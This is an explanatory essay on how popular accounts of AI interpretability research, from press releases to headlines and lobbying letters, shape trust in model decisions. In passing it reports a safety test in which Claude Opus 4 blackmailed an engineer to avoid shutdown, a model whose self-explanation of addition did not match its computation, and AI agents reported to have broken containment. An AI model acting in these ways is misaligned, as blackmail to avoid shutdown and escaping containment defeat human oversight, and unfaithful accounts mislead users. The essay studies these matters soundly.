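# How popular accounts of AI interpretability shape trust in model decisions

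## What would it mean to see why a model decided something?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour, mainly by examining its internal workings. The field exists because engineers do not write the rules that a modern AI model follows. They design a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the outputs are close to the ones they want, and researchers must then work out how those settings produce the outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

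Journalists, lawmakers, investors and professionals who use AI at work often hear interpretability research summarized as the claim that scientists can now see why a model decides what it does. People who believe this may rely on a model more than its record justifies, while people who have heard only that AI is an unknowable black box may reject good advice from it. How true the claim is depends on what "see" and "why" mean, and each word can mean several things.

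### From an input to an output

*Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, outlines the process with almost no mathematics. On the account given by Batson, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, a chatbot turns each word of a message into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a network of small computing units called artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, applies a threshold and passes on a new number. The network then produces a score for every word that could come next. The system outputs a high-scoring word and repeats the process for the next one. A network that scores loan applications works on the same principle. It takes in the entries on the form as numbers and produces a single score, and the bank refuses the loan if that score falls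 below a cut-off.

An activation is the number that a unit takes while the network processes a particular input. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, the activations at each word include a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention modules bring in information from other words, and blocks of neurons (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) transform the information at each word. Each module adds its output to the numbers in the residual stream, so after any layer the stream equals its starting values plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers can therefore ask how much a given part of the model contributed to an output. Anyone with access to the model can read these numbers, but they come without labels explaining what they represent.

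A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers associate with a concept and usually name, such as "written in French". In the simplest case, the pattern is a direction, which is a fixed list of weights, one per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the feature's strength on a given input. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, changing the feature must also change the model's behaviour in ways related to the concept. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for the pattern inside the model and for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. A reader who learns that a model "has a fraud feature" could think the model understands what fraud is, but a match with the concept shows only that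 some activations tend to rise on text about fraud.

### Why one neuron seemed to carry several concepts

Researchers first hoped to label neurons one at a time, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for years their leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has numbers to hold them by having features share those numbers.

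Suppose a network has to store two pieces of information, "mentions a dog" and "is written in French", in a single activation, and most texts have neither property. It can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. A later step can recover the first by keeping positive values and setting the rest to zero, and another can recover the second by doing the same with negative values. This fails only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two values then partly cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the case of two features in one dimension in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a threshold recovers both almost perfectly, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

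If large models work like this, examining them neuron by neuron is the wrong way to identify what they represent. Researchers therefore began to train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features. Many of the named features in news stories come from these autoencoders, which have their own limits.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and a neuron that responds to several things does not prove it. Shi and colleagues note that even features that do not overlap will produce mixed neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons, and that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. In late 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence. He had helped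 find that evidence when he and Chris Olah discovered the circuit that first introduced the phenomenon. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative ranges of a neuron, taken separately) have one main role, but he adds that the figure depends on what counts as one thing. A companion study of another Qwen model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also found one dominant role for most neurons, though some were polysemantic under any interpretation.

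The dispute is partly about which components of a model to examine. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the authorship of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes computer security with scripture if judged by what activates it, but has one function if judged by what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out concepts sharing components elsewhere in the model, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like that in the residual stream, where the pressure to save space is greater. The components that a popular account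 names, such as a neuron or a feature, therefore depend to some extent on the researchers' choice of unit, which is still in dispute.

### Three things that go by the name of explanation

News reports use "explanation" for at least three products of quite different origin.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced after the fact, typically a heat map of important pixels or a list of important inputs. Credit scoring shows how such accounts reach the public. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the models that score best on credit benchmarks are ensembles of decision trees, and the usual practice is to fit the best performer and then apply a tool such as SHAP or LIME. SHAP gives each input a positive or negative number showing how much it raised or lowered the score. Neither loan officers nor applicants read such lists, so a growing body of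 research uses language models to turn the numbers into prose. The applicant then reads a language model's description of a tool's summary of the scoring model. That summary may also be unreliable, since Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some do not respond to changes in the model's parameters.

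Findings about a model's internal mechanisms come from studying its activations, and they are stronger when researchers intervene as well as observe. Observation records what happens inside the model as it runs. Intervention removes or strengthens something inside the model and checks whether the output changes. Suppose researchers can read a loan applicant's age from the activations of a bank's network. This shows that the information is present, but the score may not depend on it. If they alter the part that carries age and the score changes, they have evidence that the network uses it. Batson describes a real case in Frazier and colleagues. Anthropic's model completed a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and a feature for that word was already active before the second line began. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Even a successful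 intervention shows only that a change inside the model alters a behaviour, which falls well short of identifying the whole mechanism.

A user who asks a model why it decided something gets the model's own account. The same Anthropic team asked a model to add two numbers and then explain how it had done so. The model described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. But the researchers saw parallel paths inside the model, one working out the last digit while others estimated the size of the sum. Batson interprets this to mean that training taught the model to add and, separately, to reproduce the way people describe adding.

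The school-method answer was plausible, meaning that it sounded right to a reader, but it lacked faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Researchers often test for faithfulness without examining the model's internals. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edited questions to find which concepts changed a model's answers, then compared these with the concepts its explanations implied were influential. On medical questions, they found explanations that misled about which evidence had affected the answer. Other results are more favourable to self-explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour on altered questions more accurately, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, once they had its explanations. Yet the same work includes a dilemma in which swapping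 the pedestrians' genders changed a model's choice in a way that contradicted its stated reasons. Both studies test whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour across inputs, so an explanation could pass and still misdescribe the internal steps. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns that asking a model to explain its prediction may influence the prediction.

The field's vocabulary does not distinguish these products consistently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses "explainability" for understanding why a model produces an output and "interpretability" for understanding how it works internally. Batson draws a similar distinction with a tennis example. When a player misses a shot, a commentator might explain that she was distracted, while an interpretation would trace the step, the knee and the low swing that led to the miss. An explanation in his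 sense has to make sense to its audience but need not be causally correct. Williams and colleagues, however, use the two words interchangeably, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka concede that no definitions are universally accepted. The word "mechanistic", which often accompanies the strongest claims, is also used inconsistently. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses, from a strict one that requires evidence of causal mechanisms to a loose one that covers the entire field, so a reader cannot infer from the label that researchers intervened on a model.

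### Four questions inside one "why"

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score applications, and it refuses a loan to a woman with a steady salary, some card debt and three changes of address in five years. She asks why. She could be asking any of these:

1. Which inputs mattered? Perhaps the changes of address lowered her score most, and the card debt came next.
2. Which internal steps produced the output? Perhaps the network combined her addresses and her occupation into a pattern that tracks insecure work, and that pattern lowered the score.
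3. What in training made the model this way? Perhaps the bank's old records contain many borrowers who moved often and defaulted. Or perhaps they contain many whom loan officers turned away out of habit.
4. Was the decision justified? That depends on whether she would have repaid, and on whether law and fairness allow a bank to count house moves against her.

Researchers have separate tools for the first three: input attribution, mechanistic analysis, and training-data attribution, which looks for the training examples behind a behaviour. They can't determine whether the refusal was justified by examining only the network, because the answer depends partly on facts and standards outside the network.

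Knowing which inputs mattered does not reveal the model's internal steps. Barez and colleagues observe that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. If two banks' networks gave the same score to every possible applicant, one might use an internal pattern for insecure work and the other a pattern for poor neighbourhoods. Any method that works by varying the application form and watching the score would still return the same reasons for both. Batson makes the same point about knowledge. A model that correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas may have worked out "Texas" and then "Austin", or it may have seen that question in training, and the right answer alone does not distinguish the two.

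The internal steps also don't show where they came from. The pattern for insecure work could look the same whether it came from real defaults or from old prejudice, and the difference matters to the applicant. Tracing a behaviour to training records addresses its origin, but most methods of this kind ignore the computation in between.

Of the four questions, justification is the easiest to bring in unnoticed, because a person who gives the reason for a decision is usually also defending it. A complete and faithful trace of the network could describe a refusal that was unlawful. A refusal could also be sound even though the network reached it badly, for example if the applicant was about to lose her job and nothing on the form showed it. How the network reached a decision is still relevant to whether the decision was justified. Finding that the score depends on a proxy for ethnicity would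 be strong evidence against the refusal, but judging the refusal wrong would also require a legal or moral premise. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* notes that applicants in most jurisdictions acquire a right to be told the reason for a decision, while the supervisor has an interest in whether the stated reason is the one that produced it. A letter listing house moves and card debt may satisfy the applicant without answering the supervisor's question.

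### Trust, reliance and their errors

Overtrust is confidence in a system beyond what its performance warrants. Overreliance is the behaviour of following the system's output when it is wrong. Either can occur without the other. A loan officer who thinks the network nearly infallible, but whose bank makes her recheck every refusal, may overtrust it without overrelying on it. A hurried colleague who privately doubts the network still overrelies on it if he approves whatever it recommends. Unwarranted distrust is also a harmful error, as when an officer overrides sound scores because nobody can tell him how the network works.

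Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs in the case at hand. A network with a long record of accurate scores on similar applicants can therefore deserve trust even if no one has explained it. A good explanation can also be a reason to trust a network less. For example, an officer who learns from a faithful account that an otherwise strong application was refused only because of three changes of address has grounds to review the refusal.

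## How does a research result become a public claim that we can see why models decide?

Most people who have a view about AI interpretability have never read an interpretability paper. They learned about the research from a company's announcement, a news report or a shared post, and at each stage a writer chose which qualifications to keep. Two results, Anthropic's circuit work of March 2025 and the October 2026 essay on neurons by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, reached unusually large audiences.

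### From a paper to a headline in one day

Anthropic published its circuit work on 27 March 2025, and reporters covered it the same day. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) set out the findings in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, including the rhyming couplet and the addition problem that Batson described on the Lawfare podcast. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, diagrams that show how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in those cases, they wrote, they had captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. They also limited their claims to the examples they studied. The model appeared to plan ahead in a few poems, and they suspected that planning was more widespread but did not claim to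 have shown it.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, kept some of the caveats. It warned that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, that some of what it reveals may come from the tools, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. It also acknowledged that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. But it left out the success rate and stated the planning result more broadly, using the poems to show that Claude plans what it will say many words ahead.

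On roughly three prompts in four, the researchers did not get an explanation that satisfied them. Someone who isn't told this, and knows only that the method captures a fraction of the computation, will expect a partial explanation of any answer.

VentureBeat's headline said Anthropic's scientists had exposed how AI "actually 'thinks'" and had discovered that it "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". Nothing in the paper corresponds to "secretly". The finding closest to lying is that the model sometimes writes out reasoning steps that don't match its internal computation, which doesn't require any intent to deceive. VentureBeat opened the article by presenting the method as the first to reveal how such systems make decisions, and mentioned only much later that it captures a fraction of the model's computation. In MIT Technology Review, Will Douglas Heaven quoted Batson's estimate that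 the team was looking at perhaps a few percent of what goes on. Jeremy Kahn, in Fortune, treated the work as a breakthrough but also told readers that the method only approximates the model and does not capture attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.

All three reporters included a serious caveat, so anyone who finished one of the articles would have known that the picture was incomplete, but people who saw only a headline in a social media feed would not. The VentureBeat headline is close to the simplest version of the public claim, which is that scientists have looked inside a model and now know how it thinks.

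### Where exaggeration enters

Researchers have measured this process in health news, where there are enough press releases for a quantitative study. In *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories. They compared the strength of claims at each stage, counting advice more explicit than the paper's, causal claims drawn from correlations, and claims about humans drawn from research on animals.

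| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news after an exaggerated release | Share of news after a sober release | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More explicit advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Humans from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an exaggerated news story after an exaggerated press release with the odds after a release that did not exaggerate. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for the animal studies runs from 15 to 211), but in all of them the odds were higher after an exaggerated release. Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was already in the universities' press releases, which the scientists had usually approved. There was little sign that exaggeration won the universities more coverage.

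Sumner and other colleagues repeated the exercise in 2016 with 534 press releases from leading journals. The odds ratios were smaller, at 2.4 for advice and 10.9 for causal claims. When they pooled the two sets, they found that the odds of a caveat in the news were nine to ten times as high if the release contained one, and journalists were no less likely to cover the research.

These are associations and could have a shared cause, since some findings may tempt everyone who handles them to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial, *Claims of Causality in Health News*, with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They rewrote some releases so that the headline and main claim matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time for releases assigned to rewriting and 52% for the rest. But press offices did not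 always use the new wording. When the researchers grouped releases by the wording sent out, the figures were 60% for releases that matched the evidence and 32% for those that did not. This larger gap is weaker evidence of cause because those groups were not randomly assigned. Again, the cautious releases did not get measurably less coverage.

An AI company's blog post differs from a university press release because the company sells the model that the paper describes and often wrote the paper too. But the Anthropic case fits the pattern in one respect, since the caveat VentureBeat repeated was the one Anthropic's writers kept in the summary. The case also suggests that a company could include an unflattering number, such as a success rate of one in four, without losing its audience.

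Some of the trouble begins with the scale on which researchers report their results. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought that many people outside the field did not realise this, partly because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. Loss, the standard measure of prediction error, gets harder to reduce as it falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are half a point. Two other researchers broadly agreed, though one added that the conversion into computing power is difficult to do well. The estimate is two years old and applies to the autoencoders of its time, but a journalist who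 reads that an intervention raised the loss by a few percent still has to tell readers whether that is a lot.

### A working hypothesis goes viral

Cammarata published his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on its own website in mid-October 2026, without a press release. A line above the essay describes it as an informal research essay and a working hypothesis, but the title states its claim without qualification.

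The claim about language models is based on the preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He is unusually open about how uncertain the 90% figure is, and adds that it also depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. He removed the figure from a draft, then restored it because early reviewers felt lost without even a rough number. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 had rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the two projects, and a reader who sees only one of the percentages will get a very different idea of the field from a reader who sees only the other.

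The essay also gives a figure of 99–100% for the last layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Cammarata had retrained with improvements to its architecture. On 16 October the Chinese technology site Leiphone ran Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), whose headline means, in part, that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The number most likely comes from that one layer, but the headline applies it to AI in general. The finance portal Sina carried the article the same evening under the same headline.

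The headline of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) exaggerates a different point. It credits Cammarata with helping to prove that AI was a tangle, but he had only helped to find examples that made superposition the leading explanation, and he now thinks he misread them. Treating the old view as proven makes his new essay seem like a sensational reversal, when it is ordinary science to propose an alternative to a hypothesis that rests on a few much-cited examples. The outlet did report the dispute directly under the headline, noting that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the claim stretched the word "readable" too far.

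MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and published its article on 19 October, with a headline about "the explosive claim that's upended the AI world". Newsroom America summarised the article the same day in *Media Monitor* (2026). According to that summary, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. The magazine linked the excitement to the industry's desire for better ways to oversee its technology, after the public had learned over the summer that swarms of AI agents built by leading firms had broken containment and caused disruption on the internet, often without the firms' knowledge.

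The magazine also reported three objections, which differ in what they attack:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch, and that it did not make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.
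- Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

Potts's charge of a hunch has lost some of its force since November, when Tigges and colleagues published the companion study with measurements and methods that other researchers began checking within weeks. The study doesn't settle his other point, because readable neurons might leave the hard problems as hard as before. Nanda had his own reasons to expect little from the result. Ten months earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards methods that solve particular safety problems. Someone who already thinks a complete account of a network is the wrong target will be less impressed to learn that its parts have clear labels.

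Hilton's 0.01% figure circulated alongside the 99% figure, and the two could both be true despite appearing contradictory. The 99% figure refers to the share of neurons in a layer whose role a person can describe, while Hilton's refers to the share of a frontier model's workings that people understand. There is also no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model someone understands, so 0.01% is best read as an expert's way of saying "almost nothing".

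Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that researchers still didn't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

A day after its summary, Newsroom America published a longer item, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which it had written from the summary alone. The new item keeps all three critics and Cammarata's own caution. But it drops much of the attribution "MIT Technology Review said", which the summary attached to nearly every statement, so a third-hand account reads like first-hand reporting. Neither item includes the label "working hypothesis" or the audit of Qwen3-32B. Their evidence comes from the old image model, in which Cammarata now thinks a neuron that fired for both cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share,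 so readers get an example from image recognition in support of a claim about language models. Both items also say the debate is over whether models are easier to understand "and therefore to monitor and control". That "therefore" is a large inference, and Potts objects to a very similar one.

A short summary by a reader on the forum LessWrong did better. In *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) warned that he might have misunderstood the essay, kept the words "working hypothesis", and called its most optimistic version highly speculative. But he applies the 90% figure to neurons, while Cammarata applies it to poles. He also says that 2–4% of neurons looked like arbitrary mixtures, which turns a gap in Cammarata's audit, where 2–4% of poles were "not yet understood", into a finding about neurons. He didn't mean to exaggerate, but small shifts like these happen whenever someone compresses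 a long technical text, and readers can't spot them without the original.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reported in mid-November that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff struggled to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The headline describes a startup that "decodes" how AI thinks, but the article describes Goodfire's technology as something that "aims to figure out" why models behave as they do. A companion newsletter, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Some of these conversations took place months before the essay appeared, so its popularity cannot have prompted them. But the essay came from a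 company whose price depends partly on how tractable investors think interpretability is. That is no evidence against its findings, though it is a reason to want outsiders to repeat them.

OpenAI also chose Goodfire as one of four organisations that will evaluate its models and safeguards from the inside (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November 2026). Goodfire's independence matters in this role, and the published protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

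### Why readable neurons would not explain a decision

Suppose Cammarata is right, and researchers have accurately labelled every neuron in the bank's network from the earlier example. The refused applicant's form activates 300 of them, with labels such as "moved recently", "steady salary" and "carries card debt". The loan officer now has a list of what the network detected. She does not know which items pushed the score below the cut-off, or by how much, or whether "moved recently" counts against an applicant only when "carries card debt" is also active. To find out, she needs to know how the neurons are connected and to test those connections with interventions. She would then have the internal steps behind the refusal, but she would still have to ask where the pattern came from and whether the bank was right.

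In a language model the list is much longer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a test used by Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models. Researchers keep only the most active neurons at each token (a word or piece of a word), set the rest to zero, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text (the rise in its loss). Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92.2% of activations in the relevant parts of a Qwen model while the loss rose by only 2.9%, which supports the idea that few neurons matter at any moment. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in each model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose in the three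 other families tested, though by only 1.4 times in one of them.

An explanation that covered everything those neurons do would need hundreds of thousands of labelled parts for each token the most capable Gemma model produces. Usually it would not have to cover everything, because the test requires the model's predictions to stay almost intact in general, while one particular answer may depend on far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful. Readable neurons could make such circuits easier to find, but somebody would still have to find the right one for the answer in question and test it.

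Other evidence also favours Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so no single neuron holds the answer. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, which is encouraging for anyone trying to interpret the process, but the explanation has to include the whole group of neurons and how they combine.

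Tigges and colleagues tested their written descriptions of neurons by giving them to another model, which could then tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing the neuron with that model's simulation of it repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. These are strong results for descriptions of a few lines, but they measure how well a description predicts one part of a model. Explaining a refusal or a diagnosis requires knowing what many parts did together on one occasion. Tigges and colleagues also trace how neurons drive one another, which is a step towards such an explanation.

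It is also uncertain how far any of this extends to the systems most people use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire studies but pointed out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures. The writer still thought it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to transfer. Headlines about "AI" or "neural networks" leave out this uncertainty.

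### Microscopes, brain scans and mind reading

Anthropic's 2025 summary described the circuit method as a kind of AI microscope. The comparison is fair in that researchers are examining something real, in detail that users never see. But a microscope magnifies an object that exists whether or not anyone looks, and two people using one can usually agree on where a cell ends. Attribution graphs, by contrast, come from a second model that researchers train to stand in for parts of the first, and people chose the names of the features in them. Researchers who study neurons and those who study autoencoder features disagree partly about whether the second model is necessary. Cammarata argues that researchers can do without it and study the network directly.

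Journalists and researchers also borrow language from neuroscience. Gao's article, for example, describes Cammarata reading the AI's "brain circuits". A brain scan suggests a clinical instrument with known error rates, operated by people who know what a lit-up region means. Neuroscientists learned to be more careful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. Analyzing a scan involves thousands of comparisons, some of which will look meaningful by chance, and the standard analysis at the time did not correct for that.

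They argue that interpretability methods can produce false findings, like the brain activity that a scan appeared to show in a dead salmon. Heat maps, probes (small classifiers that look for a concept in the activations), sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The findings on trained models may still be true, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence until researchers have compared it with what the same method produces where there is nothing to find. Tigges and colleagues included such a comparison, using random directions in place of neurons. Popular reports seldom mention whether a study had such a control, although this would be more informative than most of the details they include.

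The comparison to a brain scan also understates what AI researchers can do. A scanner records blood flow, which is an indirect and blurry sign of what neurons are doing, while a researcher with access to a model can read every activation exactly, repeat the run, and change one number to see what happens. But researchers lack a reliable way to interpret the numbers, and better measurement alone will not solve that problem.

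Mind reading is the boldest of the common metaphors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular blog post, introduces mechanistic interpretability as the science of "reading an AI's mind" (the quotation marks are in the original). Researchers have numbers, which people or other models then describe in words, and the description can be wrong even when the measurement is right. The metaphor leaves out this step by implying that the model's thoughts are already sentences, which the researcher overhears. Because we tend to assume that someone's private thoughts are what they really think, a reader may also trust a phrase extracted from a model's activations more than the model's ordinary answer, before anyone has checked that the phrase had any influence on that answer.

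### "Nobody knows how AI works"

The opposite story is just as popular and often appears in the same places. The same blog post says that training eventually produces a working AI, and that nobody really knows how. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that outsiders tend to be alarmed when they learn how little AI developers understand about how their systems work.

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accepts that Amodei was accurate in context, because he was writing about the connections inside the network, but objects to how the phrase was used afterwards. His main example is a safety test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and in 84% of runs it wrote a blackmail threat. The news site Axios reminded its readers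 that the inner workings of such models are a black box. But much of the explanation was in the published set-up, which the testers had written so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept being shut down.

The people who build these systems know much else about them. Engineers can state every arithmetic step between input and output. They know the training procedure and can test the finished model on as many inputs as they like. Companies also know what data they collected, what hidden instructions they placed before the user's message, and what their own testers found. Salvaggio wants them to publish more of this, and he uses the word "transparency" only for this kind of disclosure, as distinct from interpretability. According to the forum post *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*, Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and technology, made a sharper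 version of the argument at a 2026 conference. She said that AI companies blur the line between what nobody can know and what they have chosen to withhold, such as unpublished research and internal monitoring logs. It is hard to establish whether they do so on purpose, but the distinction is useful either way because a company could release its logs if asked, while it couldn't provide an explanation that doesn't yet exist.

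Salvaggio goes too far in the other direction when he writes that "we know how LLMs work" because they associate words in a vast space according to statistical patterns. That description fits every language model, so it cannot explain why one of them gave a particular answer. Researchers had to look inside Claude to discover that it had selected "rabbit" before it began the second line of the couplet, and that it added two numbers along parallel paths.

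A loan officer could ask the vendor which records the bank used to train the network, how often its past refusals proved sound, and whether it treats similar applicants alike. Nobody would need to label the network's neurons to answer these questions. But if she hears that nobody knows how AI works, she may conclude that there is no point in asking.

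## What happens when the claim reaches lawmakers, courts and companies?

Between 2023 and 2025, people with a financial stake in AI gave governments opposite accounts of interpretability. A venture capital firm told the White House and the UK Parliament that the black-box problem had been solved. About a year and a half later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that developers do not understand their own models, and asked governments to help secure more time to change that.

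### "Resolved"

President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Within days, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a letter to him about open-source models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In the blog post *Open Source AI* (2023), McNamara, an engineer who sided with the letter, wrote that its main concern was the order's broad definitions, which he thought could stifle open-source development. In an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, called parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that established companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves.

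One sentence of the letter dealt with interpretability. The firm wrote that supporters of safety rules often brought up black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It didn't name the advancements, but concluded that they secured "the integrity of open-source code models". The letter's signatories included Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, also made the claim at a bipartisan forum in the US Senate. The fullest account of what followed the letter is *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI.

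The firm later used the same sentence in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Most of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* has little to do with interpretability. In it, the firm describes open models as an "unbounded laboratory" for academics who cannot afford to train their own, and warns that overbearing regulation could cause the West to lose its lead over China.

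The sentence removes an obstacle to that argument. Releasing a model to everyone is risky if nobody can tell what it will do, because nobody can recall it afterwards. If its logic were readable, outsiders could check it for faults as programmers check open-source code. But an open release of a neural network contains numbers rather than readable instructions. Researchers can study those numbers, as they did with Qwen and Gemma, but they still have to work out what the numbers do.

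Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Links For February 2024* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that no AI researcher would support the claim, so the firm either didn't understand the field it was investing in or was committing perjury. That slightly overstates the case, because LeCun, an AI researcher, had signed the letter.

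However, a signature on the letter is weak evidence that the signatory believed the sentence. Carmack later said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement clearly incorrect, but he did not care much about the issue. Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the record with either government.

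They also describe a result that shows roughly where the research stood a year after the letter. In late 2024, many chatbots said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce looked at which activations were strongest when Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, gave this answer. Some were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model got the comparison right. Yudkowsky applauded the work because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought so directly. He also remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

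### Did research hype contribute?

Interpretability researchers argued online about whether their own field bears some of the blame in May 2024, when Anthropic announced that sparse autoencoders had found interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One critic thought that when people in government come to believe interpretability is solved, researchers have to ask where the idea came from. The critic said that headline claims about features in large models probably contribute. The critic also thought it fair to ask researchers to write so that others cannot easily misuse their words, but admitted that this would be a nuisance and might not be worth the effort.

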